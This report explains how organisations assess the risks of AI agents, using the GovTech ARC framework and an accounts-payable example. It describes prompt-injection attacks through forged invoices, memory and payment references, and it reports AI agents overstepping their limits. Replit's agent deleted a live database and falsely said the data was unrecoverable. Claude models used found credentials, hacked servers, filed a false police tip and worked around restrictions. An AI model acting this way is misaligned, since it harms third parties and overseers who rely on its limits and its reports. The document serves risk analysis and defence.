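# Mapping AI agents' capabilities to organisational risks and scoring the risks of autonomy, adaptability and misalignment

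## AI agents, organisational risk and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs to reach a goal set by a person. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, resolve IT requests and pay bills. Because an agent can change a record or move money before anyone checks its output, an organisation has to work out before deploying one what it can do, which parts of the organisation it could harm, and how large the risk is. Risk managers have long done this for staff, suppliers and ordinary software. Most methods for adapting their work to agents date from 2025 and 2026, and few people have checked these methods against real losses.

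Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and that the leading AI companies still do. OpenAI stresses independence from the user, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own steps, defining them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both matter to a risk manager, since an agent can do damage by acting without review or by carrying out a permitted task in a way nobody expected.

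### The parts of an agent

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduces the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (the GovTech framework) of GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency. The paper divides an agent into a model, instructions, tools and memory. The model is a large language model, which takes in and produces text. It interprets the task and works out the steps. The instructions are standing text that sets the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Tools are software that the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment service. Memory is stored information, from earlier sessions or from a knowledge base, that the system can add to the model's input.

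The parts work in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model its instructions, the task and any relevant memory, and the model writes a next step. If that step is a tool call, it names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes another step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or a stopping rule applies.

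Chatbots and AI agents can both have a model, instructions and memory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes agents by their additional capabilities, chiefly planning over several steps and using tools that act on other systems. If a chatbot gets a bank account number wrong, a person still has to use that number before any money is sent, but an agent with a payment tool may already have sent it.

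Companies have long used fixed programs to pay invoices too. But a programmer wrote the steps in advance, so the same invoice always takes the same path through them. An agent given the same invoice twice may call different tools, or the same tools in a different order. Companies want this flexibility, but it also makes the agent harder to test. IMDA advises organisations to consider whether a fixed workflow would work better, and observes that most agents in companies are hybrids that have some freedom of choice within hard-coded rules.

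### The accounts-payable agent

The example used throughout this report is a company that hands its supplier payments to a hybrid agent of this kind. The agent reads suppliers' emails, consults the supplier list and the ledger, and drafts payments. It executes payments of up to €5,000 without approval and escalates larger ones to a person. It keeps information about suppliers between sessions and makes about 200 payments a day.

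Suppose an email arrives with an invoice for €3,200. The model reads it, looks up the sender's bank details in the supplier list, and checks the ledger to see whether the company owes the money. It may also use information stored in memory, such as that this supplier usually bills at the end of the month. It then drafts a payment, which goes out because the amount is below €5,000. The model would handle a €7,000 invoice the same way, but someone in the finance department would have to approve the payment before it went out.

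The approval rule limits each unreviewed payment to €5,000, so on an ordinary day of 200 payments the agent can send out at most €1 million without review. The usual total will be lower, because not every invoice is at the limit. But the agent could exceed €1 million if it made more payments than usual, because the set-up has no limit on the day's total.

### How organisations record risk

The basic document is the risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. In the GovTech framework, each entry must include where the risk comes from (a part of the agent, the design of the wider system, or something the agent can do), how the failure happens, and what harm follows. For the accounts-payable agent, one entry might read, "A forged invoice email causes the agent to pay a fraudster." Combining every source with every kind of failure would produce a very long list with some meaningless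 entries, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by research or a real case.

Each entry then gets a rating for likelihood, which is the probability that the event happens, and one for impact, which is how bad it would be. IMDA treats risk as a function of the two and lists what raises each. Impact rises with access to sensitive data, with the power to change records as well as read them, and with actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and with the complexity of the task. Access to outside systems is on both lists. For example, strangers can email the accounts-payable agent text that the model mistakes for an instruction (a prompt injection), which raises likelihood, and the agent's payment tool can send money to bank accounts outside the company, which raises impact.

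Khoo and colleagues recommend rating the impact and likelihood of each risk on a five-point scale. In their example, a hypothetical research agent searches the web, and they rate the risk of prompt injection from malicious websites at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The hypothetical company addresses only risks rated at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, which includes this one. Of the 38 risks that apply to the agent, 10 meet that threshold, and those 10 have 17 associated controls.

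The 4 and the 5 are positions on an ordinal scale, whose numbers give an order but not equal distances. Suppose a company assigns impact ratings of 1 to 5 to losses of €1,000, €10,000, €100,000, €1 million and €10 million. Going from 1 to 2 adds €9,000, and going from 4 to 5 adds €9 million, though each is one step on the scale. A threshold still works on such a scale because it depends only on whether a rating is high enough. However, several of the formulas for scoring agents multiply ratings, such as an impact of 4 by a likelihood of 5, which assumes that the numbers measure amounts as well as order.

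A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. A filter that catches injected instructions in emails lowers the likelihood of failure, while the €5,000 limit lowers the impact of any single bad payment. Risk before controls is inherent risk, and risk after controls is residual risk. In the January 2026 version of its framework, IMDA warned that some risk will always remain and left the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. Khoo and colleagues expect residual risk to be large for agents. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one.

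Inherent and residual risk are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. IMDA counts human approval as a control, so strictly the accounts-payable agent's inherent risk is its risk with no approval limit. But many scoring methods rate how far an agent acts without approval as one of its basic properties, so they already include the limit's effect in inherent risk. Two assessors could therefore follow their instructions correctly and report different inherent risks for the same agent.

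Organisations sort agents or their actions into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny each gets. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
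|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

The accounts-payable agent has a similar but cruder arrangement. It sorts payments by amount alone, although a €4,000 transfer to a fraudster may be harder to recover than a €6,000 overpayment to a supplier of twenty years' standing. Comparing tier numbers across methods also requires care, because Dayos uses 1 for its safest work, while other schemes reserve Tier 1 for the most dangerous agents.

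### Why an inventory written at registration goes out of date

None of this helps with an agent that the risk managers do not know about, or know only from an old description. Banks have the most developed record-keeping practice. They keep inventories of their quantitative models, such as credit scorecards, and record each model's purpose, inputs and outputs, and whether independent testers have validated it. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US bank regulators call such inventories common practice, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators also exclude fixed rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank replaced an invoice-paying script with an agent, the guidance would therefore cover neither.

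Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, explain why the older practice fits agents badly. Model risk management rests on the assumption that a model keeps a stable identity between reviews, with the same weights, inputs and kind of output until someone records a change. With an agent, much of what the inventory treats as fixed depends on what is happening at run time. The agent picks its tools as it goes, and can pick differently on identical requests. It may hand part of the job to another agent, whose faults then become its own. And it usually runs on a model that an outside provider controls and can replace on a schedule of the provider's choosing. Applied to the accounts-payable agent, their argument looks like this:

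| Inventory field | Entry at registration | What can change while the entry stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Pays suppliers' invoices | Someone edits the instructions without going through change control |
| Inputs | Emails, supplier list, ledger, memory | Outsiders write the emails, and memory accumulates |
| Outputs | Payments and escalations | The route from invoice to payment differs from run to run |
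| Validation status | Passed on a given date | The provider updates the model, and the test result describes the old one |

The last row is the most serious. The component that reads the invoices is no longer the one that passed the test, but the company did not make this change, so its change-control process does not detect it.

The argument is weaker when applied to tools. An inventory can list the tools an agent is able to call, and these limit what it can do, even if nobody can record in advance which ones it will use. Narayanan and Nagaraj's own risk score relies on such a list, because it counts an agent's declared tools whether or not the agent uses them. The list loses most of its value when the agent's tool is a whole computer. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do with a screen and a browser, as IMDA points out, so an inventory entry for "browser" rules out very little.

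Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an inventory that software keeps current. The software scans each agent's configuration files and records its model version, its tools, a fingerprint of its instructions and any other agents it depends on. It assigns the agent a tier and runs the tests for that tier, and an agent without a valid test result cannot run. When the provider changes the model, the system suspends the agent until it passes again, with no waivers in the two higher-risk tiers. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that adding columns to the old inventory would not be enough, because people would still review it only periodically, which is too slow. They seem right about that.

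Speed is a problem for their version too. They suggest checking for a new model version every hour in the riskiest tier but only once a week in the safest. If the accounts-payable agent were in the safest tier, it could make about 1,000 payments in a five-day week on a model nobody had tested. In a higher tier, suppliers would go unpaid, or staff would pay them by hand, every time the provider released an update. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system only in a simulation, with 17 invented agents and synthetic data in place of a running language model, so their results don't show how often a real company would face that choice. A scan of configuration files will also miss an agent that an employee set up somewhere else. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and lists it among the risks of using many of them.

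In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators behind the April guidance, partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US administration's current term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves, but its approach to classification is useful well beyond banking. The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, and giving no weight to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. (The OCC also calls that program an agent,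 which is a broader use of the word than in this report.) The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because the harm falls within categories that banks already manage, such as operations, compliance and credit.

A company about to switch on the accounts-payable agent is in a similar position. It already has people responsible for its data, payments and access rights, and it has to tell them what will change, where the agent could do harm and how much risk it carries.

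## From what an agent can do to what can go wrong

The GovTech framework starts with capabilities, which Khoo and colleagues define as actions that an agentic system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as running code, searching the internet or changing a document. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* adds that a capability exists only when both the action and whatever enables it are present. For example, an agent with a terminal (a text window for typing commands) can't run code without permission to execute commands there, and an agent with a search service can't search without a network connection.

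### Capabilities, tools, permissions and skills

In the GovTech framework, a capability is an action that an agent's components and the design of the system around it make possible. AI researchers often use the word for a model's skill, such as how well it writes Python. Under the framework, a model that writes perfect Python has no capability to run code until someone connects it to a tool, in this case a program that executes what it writes. A permission is what other systems let the agent read, change or execute under its own identity. Khoo and colleagues call the agent's components and the surrounding design "affordances", a term they borrow from the design researcher William Gaver, who used it in 1991 for properties of the environment that make an action possible.

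For the accounts-payable agent, the payment service is a tool, the right to send money from the company's account is a permission, and reading a badly scanned invoice is a skill of the model. Paying a supplier without asking anyone is a capability.

If the payment service itself rejects unapproved payments above the company's €5,000 limit, the agent has no capability to make them. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can still make a €50,000 payment, because the service would accept it. A forged email that overrode the instructions could then cost the company ten times the limit. A risk manager therefore has to find out where the company enforces the limit, and can't find this out from a description of the agent's job.

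Khoo and colleagues test their definition on a connector for GitHub, the website where many programmers store and review code. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. With this one tool, an agent can read other people's proposed changes and also commit its own code. An inventory entry for "GitHub connector" would cover both capabilities, though committing code is much more dangerous. The company could remove that capability without changing the tool by giving the agent read-only access.

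Conversely, different products can give an agent the same capability, as Serper, SerpAPI and Perplexity's search service do. A company that switched between them would not have to rethink the risks of searching the web, but it would still have to check the new product. GovTech Singapore notes that some risks, such as weak authentication, are common to all tools, and it handles these separately from capabilities. Khoo and colleagues argue that rules for every individual tool would be too detailed and soon out of date. This seems right, given how quickly companies release connectors.

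The definition doesn't fit some of the framework's own capabilities well. For example, the framework counts planning as a capability, but an agent needs no tool to plan, so planning looks more like a skill of the model. This matters little in practice because planning accounts for only two of the risks in the register.

### Sources, failure modes and hazards

Each entry in the GovTech register links a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard, the framework's word for the resulting harm. The sources include components, design and capabilities. Khoo and colleagues divide capabilities into cognitive ones (how the agent plans and decides), interaction ones (how it deals with people and other systems) and operational ones (what it does inside the organisation's computers). The register's risks are distributed across these sources as follows.

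| Source | Parts, with the number of risks for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Model (3), tools (4), instructions (2), memory (2) | 11 |
| Design | How agents connect (3), roles and access controls (2), monitoring and traceability (2) | 7 |
| Cognitive capabilities | Planning (2), delegating to other agents (2), choosing tools (1) | 5 |
| Interaction capabilities | Conversation and multimedia (6), official communication (2), business transactions (2), internet search (2), operating a computer's screen (2), other programmatic interfaces (1) | 15 |
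| Operational capabilities | Running code (2), files and data (4), system management (2) | 8 |

The paper's text lists 13 capabilities because it separates conversation from multimedia. GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems* lists 12 because, like the register, it merges the two. It also gives fuller definitions of the two capabilities that can commit an organisation to something. Official communication means sending messages that formally represent the organisation, without prior human review. Business transactions are binding deals with outsiders, such as payments and purchases, that the agent starts and completes within set limits.

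The number of risks listed for a capability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Conversation and multimedia has six, including offensive content and copyright infringement, while business transactions has two. An agent that can only send money may be riskier than one that can plan, search and write, so Khoo and colleagues oversimplify when they write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier". They add that capabilities with a large impact need stricter controls, and the ratings later in the procedure are supposed to identify those capabilities.

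There are three failure modes. Agent failure covers poor performance, unreliability and misalignment, for example when the model misreads an amount. External manipulation means an attacker tricks the agent, for example with a forged invoice. Tool or resource malfunction means something the agent relies on, such as a supplier list with old bank details, fails or is inadequate.

Four of the nine hazard categories concern security: harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access management. The other five concern safety: illegal activities, discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation (spreading wrong information). The security categories roughly match domains that organisations already manage, such as data governance and access control.

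None of the nine categories covers money lost by mistake. If the accounts-payable agent pays €4,800 on an invoice for €480, it has committed no crime and breached no system, and the closest category, misrepresentation, fits poorly. A company can easily add its own category, since Khoo and colleagues warn against treating the categories as a rigid taxonomy, and financial loss appears in the register's entry on unauthorised transactions. But a finance team that used the list unchanged could overlook the harm it should worry about most.

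In one of the paper's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries. This is an agent failure arising from the files and data capability, and the hazards are to applications and infrastructure. In another, a tool performs a privileged action without checking who is asking. This is a tool malfunction arising from the tools component, and the hazard is to identity and access management. The 19 sources, three failure modes and nine hazards allow 513 combinations, but the register is far shorter, partly because one risk can lead to several hazards.

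The register links each risk to recommended controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls, such as logging all model inputs and outputs, as they stand. They should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Level 2 controls, such as running fraud detection on the transactions an agent proposes, are best practice for high-risk systems.

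The levels are not always consistent. Human approval for high-impact actions is a Level 1 control under several risks, but under tool misuse, human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is Level 0. Companies often can't recover a payment once it has gone out, so on a strict reading someone would have to confirm all 200 of the accounts-payable agent's daily payments, which would leave little point in having the agent. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach, which would let the company depart from a control if it gave its reasons. That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with a rule that organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand.

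### The procedure, step by step

Developers first declare the agent's capabilities by listing what the system does and comparing that with the framework's list. The declaration covers the system as a whole, so if one agent in a group of six can run code, the group has that capability. A central governance team then checks the declaration.

Next they take the linked risks from the register. The 18 risks from components and design apply to every system, and each declared capability adds its own. An early version of the framework, GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, called the risks common to every system "baseline risks".

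The developers then rate each risk for impact and likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests what the five points on each scale should mean and tells organisations to adjust them to their own circumstances. In condensed form, the scales are:

| Rating | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm or criminal liability | Almost certain, happens regularly in similar systems |
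| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or serious but reversible harm | Likely, seen in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000, no harm to people | Unlikely, needs insider knowledge or a more capable attacker |
| 1 | Minimal or no consequences | Rare, needs a highly unlikely combination of factors |

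The fourth step is to apply a relevance threshold, which removes risks that the organisation won't address individually. For healthcare, finance, law and government, GovTech Singapore suggests keeping any risk rated at least 3 for both impact and likelihood, and any risk with an impact of at least 4, however unlikely. A moderate organisation would keep only risks rated at least 3 for both. For internal tools and early start-ups, GovTech Singapore suggests keeping risks with an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 3, plus any risk with an impact of 5.

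The developers then assign controls to the risks that remain and judge the residual risk. GovTech Singapore provides no template for this last step because the judgement depends heavily on the system. It suggests asking in which situations harm could occur despite the controls. If the developers find the residual risk unacceptable, they add more controls.

GovTech Singapore applied the whole procedure to a fact-checking system that colleagues had built from six agents. Using an older version of the register, it rated 35 risks and kept six, most of which involved prompt injection or false information. After assigning controls, it identified three residual risks: sophisticated prompt injection, false statements that pass from one agent to the next, and poor judgement about which sources to trust. For the last, it planned to start with small pilots in specific subject areas and have experts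 check the answers.

In this case GovTech Singapore multiplied the impact and likelihood ratings and kept only risks that scored above 9. That gives different results from a rule requiring at least 3 on both scales. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, so it passes only the first test. A risk rated 3 on both scales scores 9, so it passes only the second. A company using the framework has to apply one rule to all its agents to be able to compare them.

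### The research agent and the coding agent

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. The first is the research agent from the previous section, which has three capabilities (planning, conversation and internet search) and 38 applicable risks, 10 of them relevant. The second is a coding agent that lets people with no technical training build web applications by describing what they want. It writes the code, runs it and puts the finished application on a test server. It has seven capabilities, including running code, managing files and managing systems, and 48 applicable risks, 25 of them relevant.

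The two results are not directly comparable, although the coding agent does look riskier. Both thresholds require an impact of at least 3, but the research agent's also requires a likelihood of 4, whereas the coding agent's requires only 3. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the coding agent's more cautious threshold accounts for part of the increase from 10 to 25.

We can't work out how much of the gap comes from the different thresholds, because the paper gives only one of the coding agent's ratings. It does give detailed ratings for the research agent. Lowering that agent's threshold to match the coding agent's would add no risks, because none of its risks has a likelihood of exactly 3 and an impact of 3 or more. The research agent would therefore still have far fewer relevant risks if both companies used the lower threshold. We can't tell how many of the coding agent's 25 relevant risks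 would remain under the stricter one.

The published totals of 38 and 48 risks don't match the register in the paper, which contains only 46. Counting from that register gives 28 for the research agent and 37 for the coding agent. The detailed ratings for the research agent also have 28 lines, of which nine are relevant. The text cites risks 53 and 54, which aren't in the register, so the published totals probably come from an earlier, longer version of it. The conference version of July 2026, in which Khoo and colleagues moved the register to the project's website, still has the old totals. This doesn't undermine the method, but 38 and 48 are best read as illustrations.

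The only published rating for the coding agent covers the risk that it overwrites or deletes database tables. Khoo and colleagues give this risk 3 for impact, because the application never leaves the test server, and 4 for likelihood, because a coding agent made by the company Replit once wiped a customer's database. Yet they also say that such failures are "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". A 4 for likelihood can therefore mean either that a failure is frequent or only that there is a well-known example of it, and the difference matters to someone estimating next year's losses.

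### Applying it to the accounts-payable agent

The accounts-payable agent plans its steps, chooses among tools, makes business transactions, works with files and data, and calls the payment service through a programmatic interface. It doesn't write to suppliers, so it has no capability for official communication. Its five capabilities bring 10 risks. Its components and design bring another 15, excluding three that arise only when several agents work together, for a total of 25.

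The company might also declare conversation and multimedia, since the agent reads emails and scanned invoices, and the total would then rise to 31. The register puts understanding and generating content in the same capability, and all six linked risks concern generated content. An agent that only reads invoices would therefore be given entries for hateful language and copyright infringement. The rating step should remove most of these entries, though reviewing them would waste some time.

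The table below rates five of the risks. It treats GovTech Singapore's dollar amounts as euros and applies the cautious threshold that GovTech suggests for finance. The ratings are illustrative because nobody has measured how often such an agent fails.

| Source | What could happen | Failure mode | Hazard | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It reads €480 as €4,800 and overpays | Agent failure | No close match | 2 | 4 | No |
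| Files and data | One forged invoice sends up to €5,000 to a fraudster | External manipulation | Illegal activities | 2 | 4 | No |
| Memory | A false note about a supplier's new bank diverts a month of payments | External manipulation | Data | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Business transactions | The agent splits a €7,000 invoice in two to avoid approval | Agent failure | Identity and access management | 2 | 2 | No |
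| Tools | The payment service accepts orders from someone posing as the agent | Tool malfunction | Identity and access management | 4 | 2 | Yes |

Neither of the two most likely losses counts as relevant, because the €5,000 limit keeps any single mistake below €10,000. But the agent makes 200 payments a day. Three forged invoices at the limit would cost €15,000, which raises the impact to 3 and makes the risk relevant. Twenty-one would cost €105,000, which raises the impact to 4. The rating therefore depends on how many bad payments go out before someone notices, and the scale doesn't specify a period for counting them. A company with an agent like this should rate the total loss it could suffer before detection rather than the loss from one event.

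For business transactions, the register recommends that a person confirm each transaction. It also suggests letting the agent only propose payments, while a separate program executes them. The second option fits this company better because the separate program could enforce the €5,000 limit, and a daily limit, in ordinary code that a forged email cannot override. GovTech Singapore also gives examples of how organisations might adapt the approval rule. In one, a manager approves anything above $1,000 and a director anything above $10,000. In another, a financial firm has two people approve every transaction. The accounts-payable agent's limit is looser than both of these rules.

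### ARCvisor

Rating a few dozen risks by hand for every agent is slow. *ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, presents an open-source web tool that automates much of this work. The user either fills in a form or gives the address of a public code repository, and a language model writes a description of the system. A small language model then picks out the capabilities that seem to apply. The tool looks up the risks linked to those capabilities in fixed files, without using a model, and a more capable model proposes impact and likelihood ratings, with reasons for each. The user sets a threshold, receives a list of controls, marks which ones are in place, describes the residual risk and exports a report.

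Whenever a model writes something, the tool prompts the user to check and correct it. The fixed files also help a large organisation, because when the governance team adds a risk or a control, every later assessment includes it.

Foo and colleagues tested ARCvisor in a small pilot with governance and engineering staff from their own organisation, who used it on real agentic systems the organisation was considering. In a survey afterwards, participants rated it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. One said it had missed a capability of his system.

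That last result deserves more attention than the averages because the tool looks up risks by capability, so missing one capability removes every risk linked to it, along with their controls. If ARCvisor missed the "files and data" capability for the accounts-payable agent, the register's entry on prompt injection through malicious files, the one closest to a forged invoice, would disappear. The user can tick the missing box, but only if they notice the omission.

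The pilot also relied on participants' own judgements of whether the tool was accurate. Foo and colleagues don't report comparing the tool's ratings with those of independent experts, or checking whether two people assessing the same system would reach the same result. They list coverage of obvious risks among the things they measured but give no score for it. They acknowledge the small sample and plan larger studies. The pilot is reasonable evidence that the tool saves time, but weak evidence that its assessments are right.

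### What the register may miss

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls. A copy published by the AI company LatticeFlow AI, *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, also lists 46 risks but 108 controls, probably because it counts a control again for each risk that shares it. Even 88 slightly overstates the number of distinct controls, because some are near-duplicates. For instance, two controls use almost the same words to limit how many queries an agent can send to outside systems at once.

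The register will miss unknown risks, because a new kind of failure can't be added until it has happened to someone or a researcher has demonstrated it. GovTech Singapore's *Why the ARC Framework?* argues that linking risks to capabilities leaves room to add more risks as agents gain new abilities. The developers' guide also tells teams to look beyond the list by asking what the worst outcome would be if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it.

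The reply works for new capabilities but less well for new ways an existing capability can fail. If a fraudster invented a new trick next month, the accounts-payable agent's capabilities would stay the same. Asking about the worst outcome may help, but the answer depends on what the people in the room can imagine. Khoo and colleagues also accept that capabilities can create risks in combination, and they leave such combinations to the assessment of residual risk.

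GovTech Singapore has a better argument against threat modelling, the usual method in computer security, in which a team maps a system's architecture and searches each part for ways to attack it. A skilled team might find attacks that no register contains. But most developers are not security specialists, and GovTech Singapore considers the process too onerous for them. An incomplete register that developers use may well prevent more harm than a thorough method they avoid, though nobody has compared the two. A company could also use the register for every agent and add threat modelling for the few that can move money or change important systems.

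The more serious objection is the lack of evidence that the framework reduces harm. In a table comparing their framework with three others, Khoo and colleagues describe their own as having "no empirical evaluation yet", and both versions of the paper leave validating the risks and controls to future work. However, the other three have no formal evaluation either, and each risk in the register is supported by a real example or an academic study.

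Such examples show that each risk is real, but not that the register contains the most important risks, that a threshold removes the right ones, or that the recommended controls prevent losses. GovTech Singapore's *Implementing the ARC Framework* says that the register "should cover most of the general risks" and that organisations can choose whether to adapt it to their own circumstances. That advice is too relaxed for the accounts-payable agent, because the unmodified framework has no hazard category for an accidental overpayment and its impact scale can screen out the frauds that a payments team sees most often.

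## Data governance, operational integrity and access control

Every risk in the register needs an owner. Sorting an agent's risks into three domains that most companies already manage assigns each one to someone who has dealt with similar risks. The capabilities in the table below come from the GovTech framework, though the framework doesn't sort them into these domains.

| Domain | Question | Capabilities that feed it |
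|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Who may see, keep, move and combine data? | Files and data, internet search, conversation, official communication |
| Operational integrity | Do systems and records stay correct, and can the company recover them? | Files and data, running code, system management, business transactions |
| Access control | Which identity may do what, and on whose behalf? | System management, other programmatic interfaces, operating a computer's screen, delegating to other agents |

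Files and data appears twice because reading a file and overwriting one are different risks, and many agents can do both.

### Data governance

Data governance covers more than secrecy, because an agent can also keep information too long or combine two harmless records into a revealing one. The accounts-payable agent might note in its memory that a supplier has started asking for early payment, and later that the same supplier has changed banks twice. The company would then have a file on the supplier's finances that nobody decided to keep.

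*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) demonstrated a leak from Anthropic's assistant Claude, using Paul's own data. The software added a daily summary of recent conversations to every new one, and Claude could search the full conversation history, search the web and open pages. Paul considered the memory secure on its own and looked for weaknesses in combining it with web browsing. In the demonstration, Claude sent Paul's name, employer and answers to security questions to a server while the conversation on screen looked harmless. Paul was the only victim, so there is no loss to report, and one demonstration is not enough to estimate how often such leaks happen.

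Claude's tool for opening pages was meant to be read-only. But opening a page always sends its address to a server, and whoever runs the server can read any text in that address. A company that classifies tools as "reads" or "writes" can therefore overlook this way for data to leave.

The accounts-payable agent has no browser and doesn't write to suppliers, yet it could leak data too. Every payment carries a short reference that the recipient sees. Suppose a supplier sends a genuine invoice for €900, with a line asking the payer to quote the price a competitor charged last month. The model treats the line as an instruction, looks up the price in the ledger, which it has permission to read, and writes it in the reference. The payment goes to the right account for the right amount, so a payments team checking for fraud would find nothing wrong. The company could prevent this by having ordinary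 code fill in the reference from the invoice number.

### Operational integrity

A well-known failure of operational integrity happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which by his account held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

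The agent had permission to change the live database, and the ban on changes was only text in a conversation, so no software enforced it. The delete command ran without anyone's approval. The agent then gave a false account of the damage, which could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. A company should therefore test its backups to find out whether it can recover its data, and never rely on the answer of the agent that caused the problem.

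Recovery is harder when money is involved. If the accounts-payable agent corrupted the ledger, the company could restore the previous night's copy, but that copy would not include payments made since then. The agent might therefore pay the same invoices again, which on an ordinary day could mean up to €1 million in duplicate payments. Before restarting the agent, someone would have to compare the ledger with the bank's records.

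### Access control

An identity here is an account under which a person or a program acts. To use the account, the person or program presents a credential, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that works like a key). Most systems check whether the credential is valid, but not why the holder is using it or whether anyone asked for the action.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent replaced an old invoice script, and the company gave it the script's login. Years ago, someone gave that login permission to edit the supplier list for a one-off clean-up, and nobody removed it. The agent can now change suppliers' bank details, though its documented role is only to consult the list. If staff use the same login for manual corrections, the log won't show whether a person or the agent made a change, and the company couldn't tell on whose behalf the agent had acted.

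In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. Fortune (2026) reported that it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data at a real company of the same name. It also kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that the system was real.

The test conditions explain part of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions. An ordinary office agent would have different instructions and more safeguards. Still, the real company's database accepted the credentials, and the mistake in the test set-up did not limit the access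 they gave.

### What Claude did on other people's websites

Some of the agents in Anthropic's next disclosure were doing much more ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) and a Korean summary, Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. The last column classifies the actions by this section's domains.

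| Kind of action | Example | Domain affected |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on someone else's server | Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted tool for a scientific analysis. It found a script that returned any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. | The university's access control |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about a homicide to the police. | The police's operational integrity |
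| Reaching data behind a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the server directly. In another case it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. | The agencies' access control and data governance |
| Avoiding limits in its own page-opening tool | Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a cap on the length of addresses. | Anthropic's own access control |

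Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is a serious problem for anyone who keeps an access list, because the list records only what the company meant to give the agent. A persistent agent may also use whatever else it finds, including tokens that somebody left in a settings file. Whoever manages access therefore has to search for credentials the agent could reach, as well as review the ones it was given.

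Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of these incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic document, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions.

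If the accounts-payable agent needs five outputs per payment, it produces 1,000 a day. If each output counts as one completion, a rate of 0.01% would mean one workaround every ten days. The true figure could be far lower, since 0.01% is a ceiling and comes from different work. But a rate that seems negligible per output can still matter to a company whose agent runs all day.

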